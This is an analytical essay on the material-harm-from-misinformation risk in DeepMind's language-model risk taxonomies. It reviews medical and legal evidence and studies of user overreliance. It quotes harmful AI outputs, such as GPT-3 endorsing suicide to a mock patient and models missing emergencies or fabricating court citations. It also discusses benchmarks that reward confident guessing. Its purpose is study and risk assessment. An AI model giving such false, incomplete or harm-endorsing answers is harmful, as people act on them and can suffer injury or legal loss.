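# Material harm from false information in DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks

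## What do the two DeepMind papers say about material harm from false information?

In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a taxonomy of the harms that language models might do. One of its 21 risks is that people come to material harm by acting on false or poor answers. Its leading examples are from medicine and law, where someone might believe a wrong answer about a symptom or a legal rule and become ill or face legal action as a result. A shorter version of the taxonomy, published in June 2022, changed what counts as an instance of this risk.

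A language model (LM) is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text, typically from the web, by adjusting its internal settings so that the sequences in that text come out as likely. The standard method splits the probability of a whole passage *w* into a chain of smaller predictions:

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

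A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. To generate text, a program draws a word from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, works this way, and much of the DeepMind group's evidence comes from tests of it.

The long version of the taxonomy is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021). Its 23 authors all worked at DeepMind, a few of them also at universities, and they wrote it between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. They wanted to help organisations that build language models make responsible decisions, to inform public debate and to steer research towards remedies. They did not try to weigh risks against benefits, so the paper has an entry on bad medical advice but none on people whom good advice might help. The same 23 people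 wrote the short version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In it they describe their method, which was to hold workshops where DeepMind researchers tried to foresee problems, then read widely in the literature to catch what the workshops had missed.

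The 2021 paper sorts the risks into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, information hazards (true information that causes harm when it gets out), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from conversation with a human-like system, and harms related to jobs, access and the environment. It uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading information given without intent to mislead. Deliberate falsehood is disinformation, which falls under malicious uses. The paper's categories therefore separate the harm done when a swindler uses an LM to write false medical advice from the harm done when an LM gives a patient the same advice by accident.

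The 2021 paper has three entries on misinformation, each with a short invented dialogue. The first covers false or misleading information. In its dialogue, a person asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India, and the model wrongly replies that British drivers keep to the right. The harm here is a false belief. The second entry, on material harm, covers cases where someone acts on such a belief, for example by driving on the right in London. The third covers models that lead users to act unethically or illegally. In its dialogue, a person asks about constant fights with a wife, and the model cites made-up research in favour of "physical escalation". The entries overlap, since the made-up research is also false information, and a user who hits a spouse because of it has caused material harm.

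### The entry as it stood in 2021

In the dialogue for material harm, a person who has a sudden headache, feels faint and nauseous, and sees double asks whether there is a risk to their health. The reply is "No, you are probably just hungover." In a footnote, Weidinger and colleagues say these are symptoms of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst, and need immediate emergency attention.

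The text that follows describes the harm as indirect because a person has to believe the answer and then act or fail to act on it. Wrong information about dosages may lead people to hurt themselves. False legal advice, such as on which drugs or weapons a person may own, may lead someone to commit a crime unintentionally or lose money. The text treats medicine and law as sensitive domains, where acting on a false belief can be especially serious, but it also includes topics that seem harmless, such as weather forecasts and traffic rules. For example, a driver who follows the wrong rules in a new country can cause a crash.

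The entry also covers information that isn't strictly false, because an answer that leaves out something critical, or presents it misleadingly, can also produce a harmful false belief. A reply could therefore belong here even if every line passed a fact-check. The hangover reply comes close to being such a case. Apart from its opening "No", it offers a guess that might well be right for many people with a headache and nausea. It is dangerous because it doesn't mention the rare cause that needs an ambulance.

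The scope of the risk varies slightly within the 2021 paper. The overview table refers to harm from "misinformation", the introduction to the misinformation area refers to "false information", and the heading of the entry refers to "false or poor information". Only the last leaves obvious room for omissions and for bad advice that contains no factual error. Neither paper defines "material harm". In its area on discrimination, the 2021 paper uses "material" for the unfair allocation of resources such as jobs or credit, but that sense does not fit here. Going by the examples in the misinformation entry (injury, an unwitting crime, lost money), the phrase means a concrete setback to somebody, beyond the false belief itself.

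### What changed in 2022

The short version keeps the title and most of the examples. The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| | 2021 entry | 2022 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Wrong dosages; the aneurysm dialogue | Wrong dosages |
| Law | Advice on drugs or weapons, leading to a crime or a financial loss | Advice on drugs or weapons, leading to a crime |
| Everyday domains | Weather and traffic rules, both as illustrations | Weather as an illustration, traffic law as evidence |
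| Omitted or misleading information | Counts explicitly | Not mentioned |
| Unethical or illegal acts | A separate risk | Part of this risk |

The last change reduced the misinformation area from three entries to two. (Weidinger and colleagues still give the total number of risks as 21, though the 2022 paper has headings for only 20.) The merger removes the overlap between the second and third entries but makes the taxonomy somewhat less clear, because the combined entry also covers answers that endorse cruelty, which may contain no false statements. Making a model more accurate would not reduce that part of the risk.

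Removing the sentence on omission, by contrast, makes the entry narrower. The 2022 paper may have cut it only to save space, since its introduction to the area still lists "misleading" and "poor quality" output. But a reader who goes straight to the entry will read about false beliefs and unethical advice and find no warning that a true but incomplete answer can do the same harm. The sentence on omission seems to be the wrong one to cut, given the evidence from voice assistants discussed below.

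The 2021 paper lists financial loss as one possible result of false legal advice, but the 2022 paper omits those words. Neither version of the entry names finance as a domain. It is reasonable to apply the entry to investment or tax advice, given the "e.g." in its title, but neither version discusses such advice.

### How much had anyone observed?

Both papers classify each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and both classify this one as observed, but they explain the term slightly differently. In the 2021 paper, a risk is anticipated if further work is still needed to "indicate real-world manifestations", which implies that an observed risk already has some. In the 2022 paper, an observed risk need only have "already been evidenced in LMs", which is a lower standard because a bad output in a laboratory would meet it.

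The 2021 paper describes every observed risk as a "well-documented problem", but a reference table at the back lists only one item of evidence for material harm, compared with nine for the spread of false or misleading information. That item is a 2020 news story from The Register, *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment*, which the papers cite under the name of its reporter, Quach.

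Both DeepMind papers use an exchange from a test by Nabla, a French digital health company, as their example of the risk. Nabla's account of the test, *Doctor GPT-3*, is by Riera, a machine learning engineer, Rousseau, a cardiovascular doctor, and Baudelaire, a product manager. The team tried GPT-3 on healthcare tasks in roughly increasing order of medical sensitivity, from booking appointments through insurance queries and emotional support to diagnosis. In the emotional-support test, a mock patient wrote of feeling very bad and asked, "should I kill myself?" GPT-3 replied, "I think you should."

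The chatbot's answer is shocking, but it is awkward evidence of material harm because the patient did not exist and nobody was harmed. According to The Register, Nabla built the chatbot for mock scenarios and never meant it for real use. OpenAI's guidelines at the time already listed medical and psychiatric diagnosis as an unsupported use of the model. The answer is also not false in the ordinary sense, since it endorses an act rather than asserting a fact about medicine or law. It could count as "poor" information, but in the 2021 scheme it fits more naturally under the neighbouring risk, whose description mentions outputs that endorse harmful behaviour. The example fits better in the 2022 scheme, which merged the two risks.

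The scope of the 2022 paper raises another difficulty. Weidinger and colleagues set aside risks that depend on specific applications, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, and a GPT-3 chatbot that answers a suicidal patient looks very much like such an application. A defender of the paper could reply that the fault lay in the underlying model, which Nabla had not retrained for the purpose, and Weidinger and colleagues probably saw it that way.

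The choice is odd because the same test produced plainer cases. Riera and colleagues report that GPT-3 missed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill. This is nearly the same as the aneurysm dialogue, but with a real model instead of an invented one. In another diagnosis, the output did not account for a little girl's fever, which pointed to a sinus infection, and mentioned a rash she did not have. The Register reports another case, in which a patient was struggling to breathe and the model advised stretching. Nabla's team judged GPT-3 too unreliable to support doctors on drug dosages and other specific medical questions, partly because its wrong answers were fluent and came with no reference that a physician could check. They worried that a tired emergency doctor might mistake a well-formed sentence for a medically sound one.

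They also varied GPT-3's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. GPT-3 gave two contradictory answers to the same question at a high setting, and the same answer every time at zero. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence of how often such a system goes wrong, and Riera and colleagues published examples but no error rate.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, later listed the test as an incident, but its editors then downgraded it to an "issue" because it did not meet their revised criteria. The page for *Incident 287* still lists Nabla's customers as the harmed party, although the same sentence describes the system as "deployed by none". An automatic classifier on that page files the case under lack of capability or robustness, not misinformation.

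The label fits the output, since by the end of 2020 people had seen an LM produce dangerous medical answers, but it does not fit the harm, which is the subject of the entry. Both papers give a more cautious label, "anticipated risk", to overreliance, meaning that people act on a system's answers more than their accuracy warrants. The overreliance entry deals more narrowly with trust invited by a human-like manner, but it is the closest the taxonomy comes to describing how a false answer leads to harm.

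The 2022 paper adds two items under "Evidence". The first is that several LMs failed to distinguish reliably between ethical and unethical actions. In the 2021 paper, which gives more detail, GPT-3 scored only marginally above chance at matching virtues such as honesty or humility to descriptions of what somebody did. The authors infer from this that models may advise unethical behaviour. The inference is fair, though the test involved no user and no advice.

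The other item is the driver in a foreign country who is given false information on traffic law. The 2021 paper uses this as an illustration, and the 2022 paper still says only that such information "could cause harm". Both cite Reiter's *Could NLG systems injure or even kill people?*, an October 2020 blog post about natural language generation (NLG), the field that builds software to write text, often from data. The post discusses RoadSafe, a research system that wrote weather forecasts for the people who decide where to grit roads against ice. A few paragraphs cannot pick out every spot that may freeze, so RoadSafe used phrases like "far Southern regions", and engineers might disagree about what such a phrase covers. If one of them left a stretch ungritted as a result, a serious accident could follow. This fits the papers' remark about weather forecasting well, but the body of the post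 does not discuss traffic law, so it does not support their remark about traffic rules.

Reiter notes that RoadSafe never went into operation and that engineers would have consulted other sources anyway. Reiter also describes a diet app whose suggestions were dangerous for one man in a pilot study because the app had not taken his diabetes into account. Reiter says he knew of no case in which an NLG system had actually injured anyone, but he uses the examples to argue that researchers should study the worst text their systems can produce.

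### Older evidence from voice assistants

The entry's citations for the dosage example offer stronger evidence on the step from answer to action. One of the two works cited there is a short test of phone assistants. Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) asked Siri, Google Now, Cortana and S Voice simple questions about mental health, violence and physical health, and found the responses inconsistent and incomplete. Those topics have little to do with dosages. *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* compares these results with a June 2018 retest, in which answers had improved overall but still only two of four assistants responded appropriately to "I want to commit suicide".

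The other work fits much better. In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore and colleagues (2018) brought 54 people into a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston and gave them medical problems to solve with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Each participant worked through two medication scenarios and one emergency scenario with each assistant. In a typical scenario, the participant had a headache and wanted to know what to take, but was allergic to nuts, had asthma and took a blood thinner. Participants asked in their own words, as many times as they liked within five minutes, and then told the researchers what they would do.

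An internist and a pharmacist rated each of these intended actions on a scale from no harm to death. They assumed the worst case, including that the person might repeat the action over time. Of the 394 tasks with complete data, participants gave up or ran out of time in 226 and named an action in 168. The raters found that 49 of those 168 actions (29 per cent) could have caused some harm, including 27 (16 per cent) that could have caused death. These are 12 and 7 per cent of all 394 tasks.

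Alexa failed on 92 per cent of its tasks, so it seldom gave participants a bad answer to act on, and it led to only two potentially harmful actions. Siri, which usually returned a list of web pages, failed on 22 per cent and led to 27 potentially harmful actions. Participants were most satisfied with Siri and most inclined to follow its recommendations.

Bickmore and colleagues then traced 44 of the harmful cases to their causes, and their error table is directly relevant to the sentence that the DeepMind group cut in 2022. The assistant gave wrong information or wrong results in only ten of the 44 cases. In 25, the participant acted on partial information. In seven of these, the assistant gave an incomplete answer to a complete and correct question. In another nine, the most common pattern among the 44, the participant left out part of the scenario, the assistant responded correctly to what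 remained, and the participant took that as the answer to the whole. The researchers blamed the assistant alone in 13 cases, the user alone in 20 and both in 11.

Some of the dangerous decisions in the transcripts had little to do with false statements. One participant asked Siri how many drinks were safe while taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Another asked Alexa to define ginseng and Coumadin, a blood thinner, got both definitions, and decided that the two were safe to take together. The judges rated both decisions as potentially fatal. The researchers attributed the first to incorrect information but counted Alexa's answers in the second case as correct.

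The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The sample was small, the researchers wrote scenarios they knew were beyond the assistants' abilities, and the worst-case ratings don't measure how often such harm would occur. No participant actually took any medication. Only eight participants used a voice assistant regularly, so the rest may have trusted or misunderstood the devices in ways that regular users would not. On the other hand, nearly all of them had adequate health literacy, and people with less might have fared worse.

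The larger difficulty for the DeepMind taxonomy is that the assistants of early 2018 were not LMs of the kind it covers. They recognised speech, matched it to a command or a search, and read out or displayed the result. Many of their errors began with a misheard phrase or a web page that did not fit the question, and such errors tell us little about a system that composes its own answers. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 section on conversation that most existing chatbots and voice assistants did not rely on LMs. They cite the Boston study to illustrate the problem but do not include it in their table of evidence.

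## Why did the authors expect false answers, and why would users act on them?

A language model's false answer does material harm only if somebody acts on it. The two DeepMind papers explain at some length why models produce false answers, starting with how developers train them. The papers say much less about why people would act on those answers. Their boldest claim on that point, which appears in full only in the 2021 paper, is that a more accurate model may be more dangerous than a less accurate one.

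### Likely text need not be true

Training raises the probability that a language model gives to the text in its corpus, but no step checks whether that text is true. A model that matches its corpus well will therefore give a fairly high probability to a falsehood that many people have written down. Weidinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect that even powerful models will sometimes produce false statements.

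One reason to expect false answers is the content of the training corpus. Text from the web includes mistakes and deliberate disinformation, but also novels, poems and jokes that nobody meant as fact. A story might say "Dragons live behind this mountain range", and a model trained on it may draw on that sentence to answer a scientific question. Phrases and names can also be common in text without being correct answers. People often write "pigs fly", for example, and GPT-3 tended to answer factual questions with common names such as "America" when the right answer was something rarer, such as a town in Namibia.

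Removing false statements from the training data would not be enough to prevent false answers, as the 2021 paper shows with an example. A model trained only on true sentences, including "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat", which does not appear in the training data and may be false. Developers can't simply remove this tendency, because a model also writes new true sentences by recombining familiar patterns.

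The papers also point out that a true sentence and its opposite can look almost identical, as with "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly". They cite a 2020 study by Kassner and Schütze, in which two older models, ELMo and BERT, did not reliably tell such statements apart. Other sentences are true only at a certain time or place, or when a certain person says them, such as "Obama is president", which was true for eight years. Training text often leaves out that context. The DeepMind group, following a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, suggests that a system trained on words alone may lack the link to the world that it would need to judge whether such sentences are true.

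They infer from this that making models larger will not fully solve the problem. The 2021 paper cites tests by Lin and colleagues in which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The 2022 paper reports that larger models do better on factual questions on balance, though still unreliably. It lists greater size among the remedies and says only that it will "likely" be insufficient.

### What later theory supports

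The best support for the Leila argument came nearly four years later, from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a corpus with no errors at all and prove that a model fitted to it will still produce some. (A "hallucination", in their usage, is a plausible falsehood.) Their proof links writing to an easier task, which is to decide whether a given text is valid. Imagine a test made up half of valid texts and half of random errors, and let the model act as the judge by counting a text as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Then:

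error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that it gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible texts that are valid and erroneous, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies at the threshold. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and ordinary training tends to make δ small. The remaining term is the misclassification rate, which is high wherever the truth follows no pattern.

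A related theorem sets a minimum rate for such errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model whose probabilities are well calibrated should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because his appears in many places. Models should likewise make fewer errors about the usual dose of a common painkiller than about an obscure local by-law, although neither is random in the way that the theorem assumes. The theorem holds for any training algorithm, so the same minimum applies to a larger well-calibrated model trained on the same data. This gives the DeepMind group's view of scale a firmer basis than it had in 2021.

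But the result covers only "base" models, which have been through only the first stage of training. The 2022 DeepMind paper likewise limits itself to "raw LMs". Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They also note that further training, which the chatbots people use have had, makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The argument that models repeat falsehoods from their training data is therefore weaker for these chatbots than for GPT-3.

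The theory is also less about truth than it may seem. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, notes that "fact" in that framework means anything that belongs to the distribution of documents. If Leila owns a cat but no document could say so, the statement that she owns one counts as a hallucination. An error in Wikipedia also counts as a fact for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids the problem with Wikipedia's errors by assuming that the training text is valid, and adds that real text should produce more errors.

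Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive the further training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The team proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a model would lose nine points for a mistake, so guessing would raise its expected score only if its confidence were above 90 per cent. The DeepMind papers make no similar argument.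 They trace false answers to the corpus and the training objective, whereas developers could change the rewards for guessing.

### Which of the other arguments have lasted?

The 2021 paper says it is "not clear" whether a model can reliably determine truth from patterns in text. The 2022 paper says more bluntly that LMs do not learn patterns that would allow this. The earlier wording has held up better. Reviewing previous work, Kalai and colleagues report that a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, help to predict whether the answer is accurate. They also reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4, before its later training, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probability it gave to an answer was a good guide to how often such answers were right. It was less well calibrated after that training. Likelihood is not the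 same as truth, but for some kinds of question it is useful evidence of truth. These signals are still not reliable enough to catch every dangerous answer.

The argument from "birds cannot fly" has held up worst, because its evidence came from models that nobody would now consult for advice. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's new model scored about 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A model that regularly confused a statement with its negation could not score that high.

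The problem of missing context is only partly solved. A chatbot can now receive the date or a user's location along with the question, so the training data need not contain them. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in small artificial worlds, including chess games and grid maps, where the researchers knew every fact. The leading models were almost perfect on what they had directly observed, but still made mistakes about what they had to remember and what would happen next. Users can also leave out context, as some participants did in Bickmore and colleagues' study of voice assistants when they omitted the details that made their question dangerous.

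Error rates have fallen a good deal as models have grown, but developers have changed much more than size. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Developers have also given models access to search. In a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, which covers real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, 4.5 per cent of claims were incorrect for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, compared with 12.7 per cent for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim was 4.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 22 per cent for o3.

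For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 4.2 per cent on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not give separate figures with and without search, so the result does not show how much search contributed. The benchmark is also hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the two figures temporarily changed to 2 and 9.4 per cent around the launch. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of test items. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, which is probably real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports substantially fewer errors on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model, but these cases are unusually hard, so the result is weak evidence about error rates in ordinary use.

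According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 per cent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. This second-hand figure is the measure closest to the DeepMind entry, but it is a relative fall and doesn't show how many false claims remain.

Progress has not been uniform either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that do not exist. Their rates ranged from 3.63 to 5.02 per cent of package mentions, and the best model did about as well as the best model of 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, but it showed that newer or larger models were not always better at recalling package names, which are the kind of arbitrary fact that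 Kalai and colleagues single out in their theory.

### Would a more accurate model do more harm?

The 2021 paper says that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may "arguably" be a greater hazard than one that is right 50 per cent of the time. People would come to rely heavily on the more accurate model, so its rare mistakes would have more serious consequences. The paper makes this claim in its entry on false information, not the one on material harm, and gives no evidence for it. The 2022 paper omits the claim from its misinformation section, but its introduction includes a weaker version, that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others.

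It helps to write the claim as a product:

expected harm = questions asked × error rate × share of wrong answers acted on × severity

Out of 1,000 questions, the better model answers 10 wrongly and the worse one answers 500 wrongly. If the questions are equally serious, the better model does more harm only if people act on its wrong answers more than 50 times as often. The table shows some cases, using invented figures for reliance, extra questions and severity.

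| Assumption | Harm from the 50% model | Harm from the 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| People act on 1% of the worse model's wrong answers and 90% of the better model's | 5 | 9 |
| People act on 10% and 90% | 50 | 9 |
| 10% and 90%, but people ask the better model six times as many questions | 50 | 54 |
| 10% and 90%, but mistakes by the better model are six times as severe | 50 | 54 |

The first row holds only if people act on fewer than 2 per cent of the worse model's wrong answers, since they can't act on more than 100 per cent of the better model's. They would have to distrust the worse model almost completely. The last two rows are easier to believe, because someone who finds a system useful may well ask it more questions, and may start to ask about chest pain as well as recipes.

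Results from recent experiments can replace some of the invented figures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

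In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. When the adviser was wrong in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96 per cent of students who had seen it be right every time and 71 per cent of those who had seen it be right half the time. These groups were small (24 and 21 people), and the questions were those the students had been least sure about. Still, the ratio is about 1.4, far below 50. At those rates, and taking the perfect record to represent 99 per cent accuracy, people asking 1,000 questions would adopt about 10 wrong answers from the better model and 355 from the worse one.

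A third experiment was a harder test because the student had already answered the fifth question correctly and with great confidence. Students who received feedback gave up the right answer 67 per cent of the time if the adviser had always been right before, and 21 per cent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Students took the adviser's record into account only when someone told them what it was. Jones and colleagues point out that it may take a long time to find out that financial or dietary advice was wrong, and much the same is true of many medical and legal questions.

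This undercuts the 2021 paper's account of how reliance develops. The students mostly began with a lot of trust and lost some when they saw mistakes, rather than building up trust in a good adviser. When people don't see the mistakes, they may trust a poor model about as much as a good one, and then the poor model does far more harm.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people were similarly willing to follow bad advice. They gave people reasoning puzzles and optional access to a chatbot secretly set up to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), accuracy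 was 25 percentage points higher than among people without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In another of their experiments, with 450 people, half received immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Because the same people received both the feedback and the payment, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with both, people still accepted most of the faulty advice.

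These studies measure answers to puzzles rather than actions that could cause harm, such as swallowing a pill or missing a court deadline. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual measures, such as the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. People may not check more carefully when their health is at stake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions, and did worse. It also warns that ignoring good advice can harm people, which the formula above leaves out. Including this harm would count further against the 50 per cent model, because its users would have much more reason to ignore its answers.

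The experiments are little help in judging the other two factors, since the researchers chose the questions and nothing serious depended on them. Outside a laboratory, people can stop using a system that is obviously bad. Bickmore and colleagues tested several voice assistants and found that Alexa failed at most tasks and led to few dangerous decisions, while the more capable Siri led to many. If the 99 per cent claim is right, it is probably because people take more questions, and more serious ones, to a system that seems to work.

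The weaker version in the 2022 introduction is easier to defend. A model may be excellent at questions whose answers users can check and much worse at those they can't. Its success on the first kind then leads people to act on a larger share of its wrong answers, without reducing its errors on the second. Jones and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in their experiments with feedback, where four correct answers made students more likely to accept a fifth that was wrong.

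## How much harm from false medical, legal and financial answers has been shown?

To show that a language model materially harmed someone, one has to establish that it gave a false or incomplete answer, that the person formed a belief from it, that they acted or failed to act because of that belief, and that this caused a loss that would not otherwise have happened. Nabla's test of GPT-3, the DeepMind papers' main example, covered only the model's answers. Bickmore and colleagues' study of voice assistants also covered what people said they would do. The loss is usually the hardest part to establish, because people also misjudge symptoms and lose court cases without using a chatbot.

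### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different LM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would, which for most people meant a web search or their own knowledge.

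The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
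|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The table shows that information was lost in two ways. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out details the model needed. And when the model did mention a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of those were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent.

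Some of the models' answers were also dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that a burst aneurysm can cause, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. That advice is about as bad as the hangover reply that Weidinger and colleagues invented for their 2021 paper.

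The experiment therefore shows that people got bad answers. It gives weaker evidence about their beliefs and actions, because participants only said what they would do. It can't show any resulting loss, because nobody was ill. People with a real and frightening headache might also describe it more fully, or press the chatbot harder, than people paid £2.25 to imagine one.

The study also tested old models. Its data date from August to October 2024, and false answers have become less common since then. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better. Their results give some reason for caution, because in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the relevant conditions while participants using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenario. When the researchers replaced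 the participants with a second LM, this simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, so an automated test would have missed much of the problem. Newer models might close most of the gap by asking about missing symptoms, but more medical knowledge alone might not be enough.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a hospital case report, describes the best-documented example of actual injury in this area. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They eventually found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre in his blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital and was still well two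 weeks after discharge.

A man who had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. It is well established that he did this and that it injured him, but what ChatGPT told him is less certain because his doctors never saw the conversation. He reported reading that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors thought this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning.

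If the man's conversation went the same way, the answer may have contained no false statement. The case would still count as material harm under the 2021 entry, which includes critical omissions. ChatGPT probably contributed to the injury, but this has not been proved. The man had already chosen an eccentric diet and might have found bromide some other way, although his doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned it. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded by referring the reporter to its service terms.

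Lawsuits describe many more injuries, but these are still allegations. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. The suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and a court could agree without deciding whether any particular answer injured someone. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections. The reply does not address the accuracy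 of ChatGPT's medical answers.

### Legal advice

Courts have produced far more records of false answers than hospitals have, because a judge or an opponent can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected court decisions about false AI material since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 in late November 2026. Charlotin's collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material that an AI made up. In every such entry, therefore, somebody acted on the made-up material by filing or submitting something to a court.

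*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. The share seems to be higher in Canada, where Law360 Canada reports that people representing themselves supplied the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions involving such cases (78 per cent).

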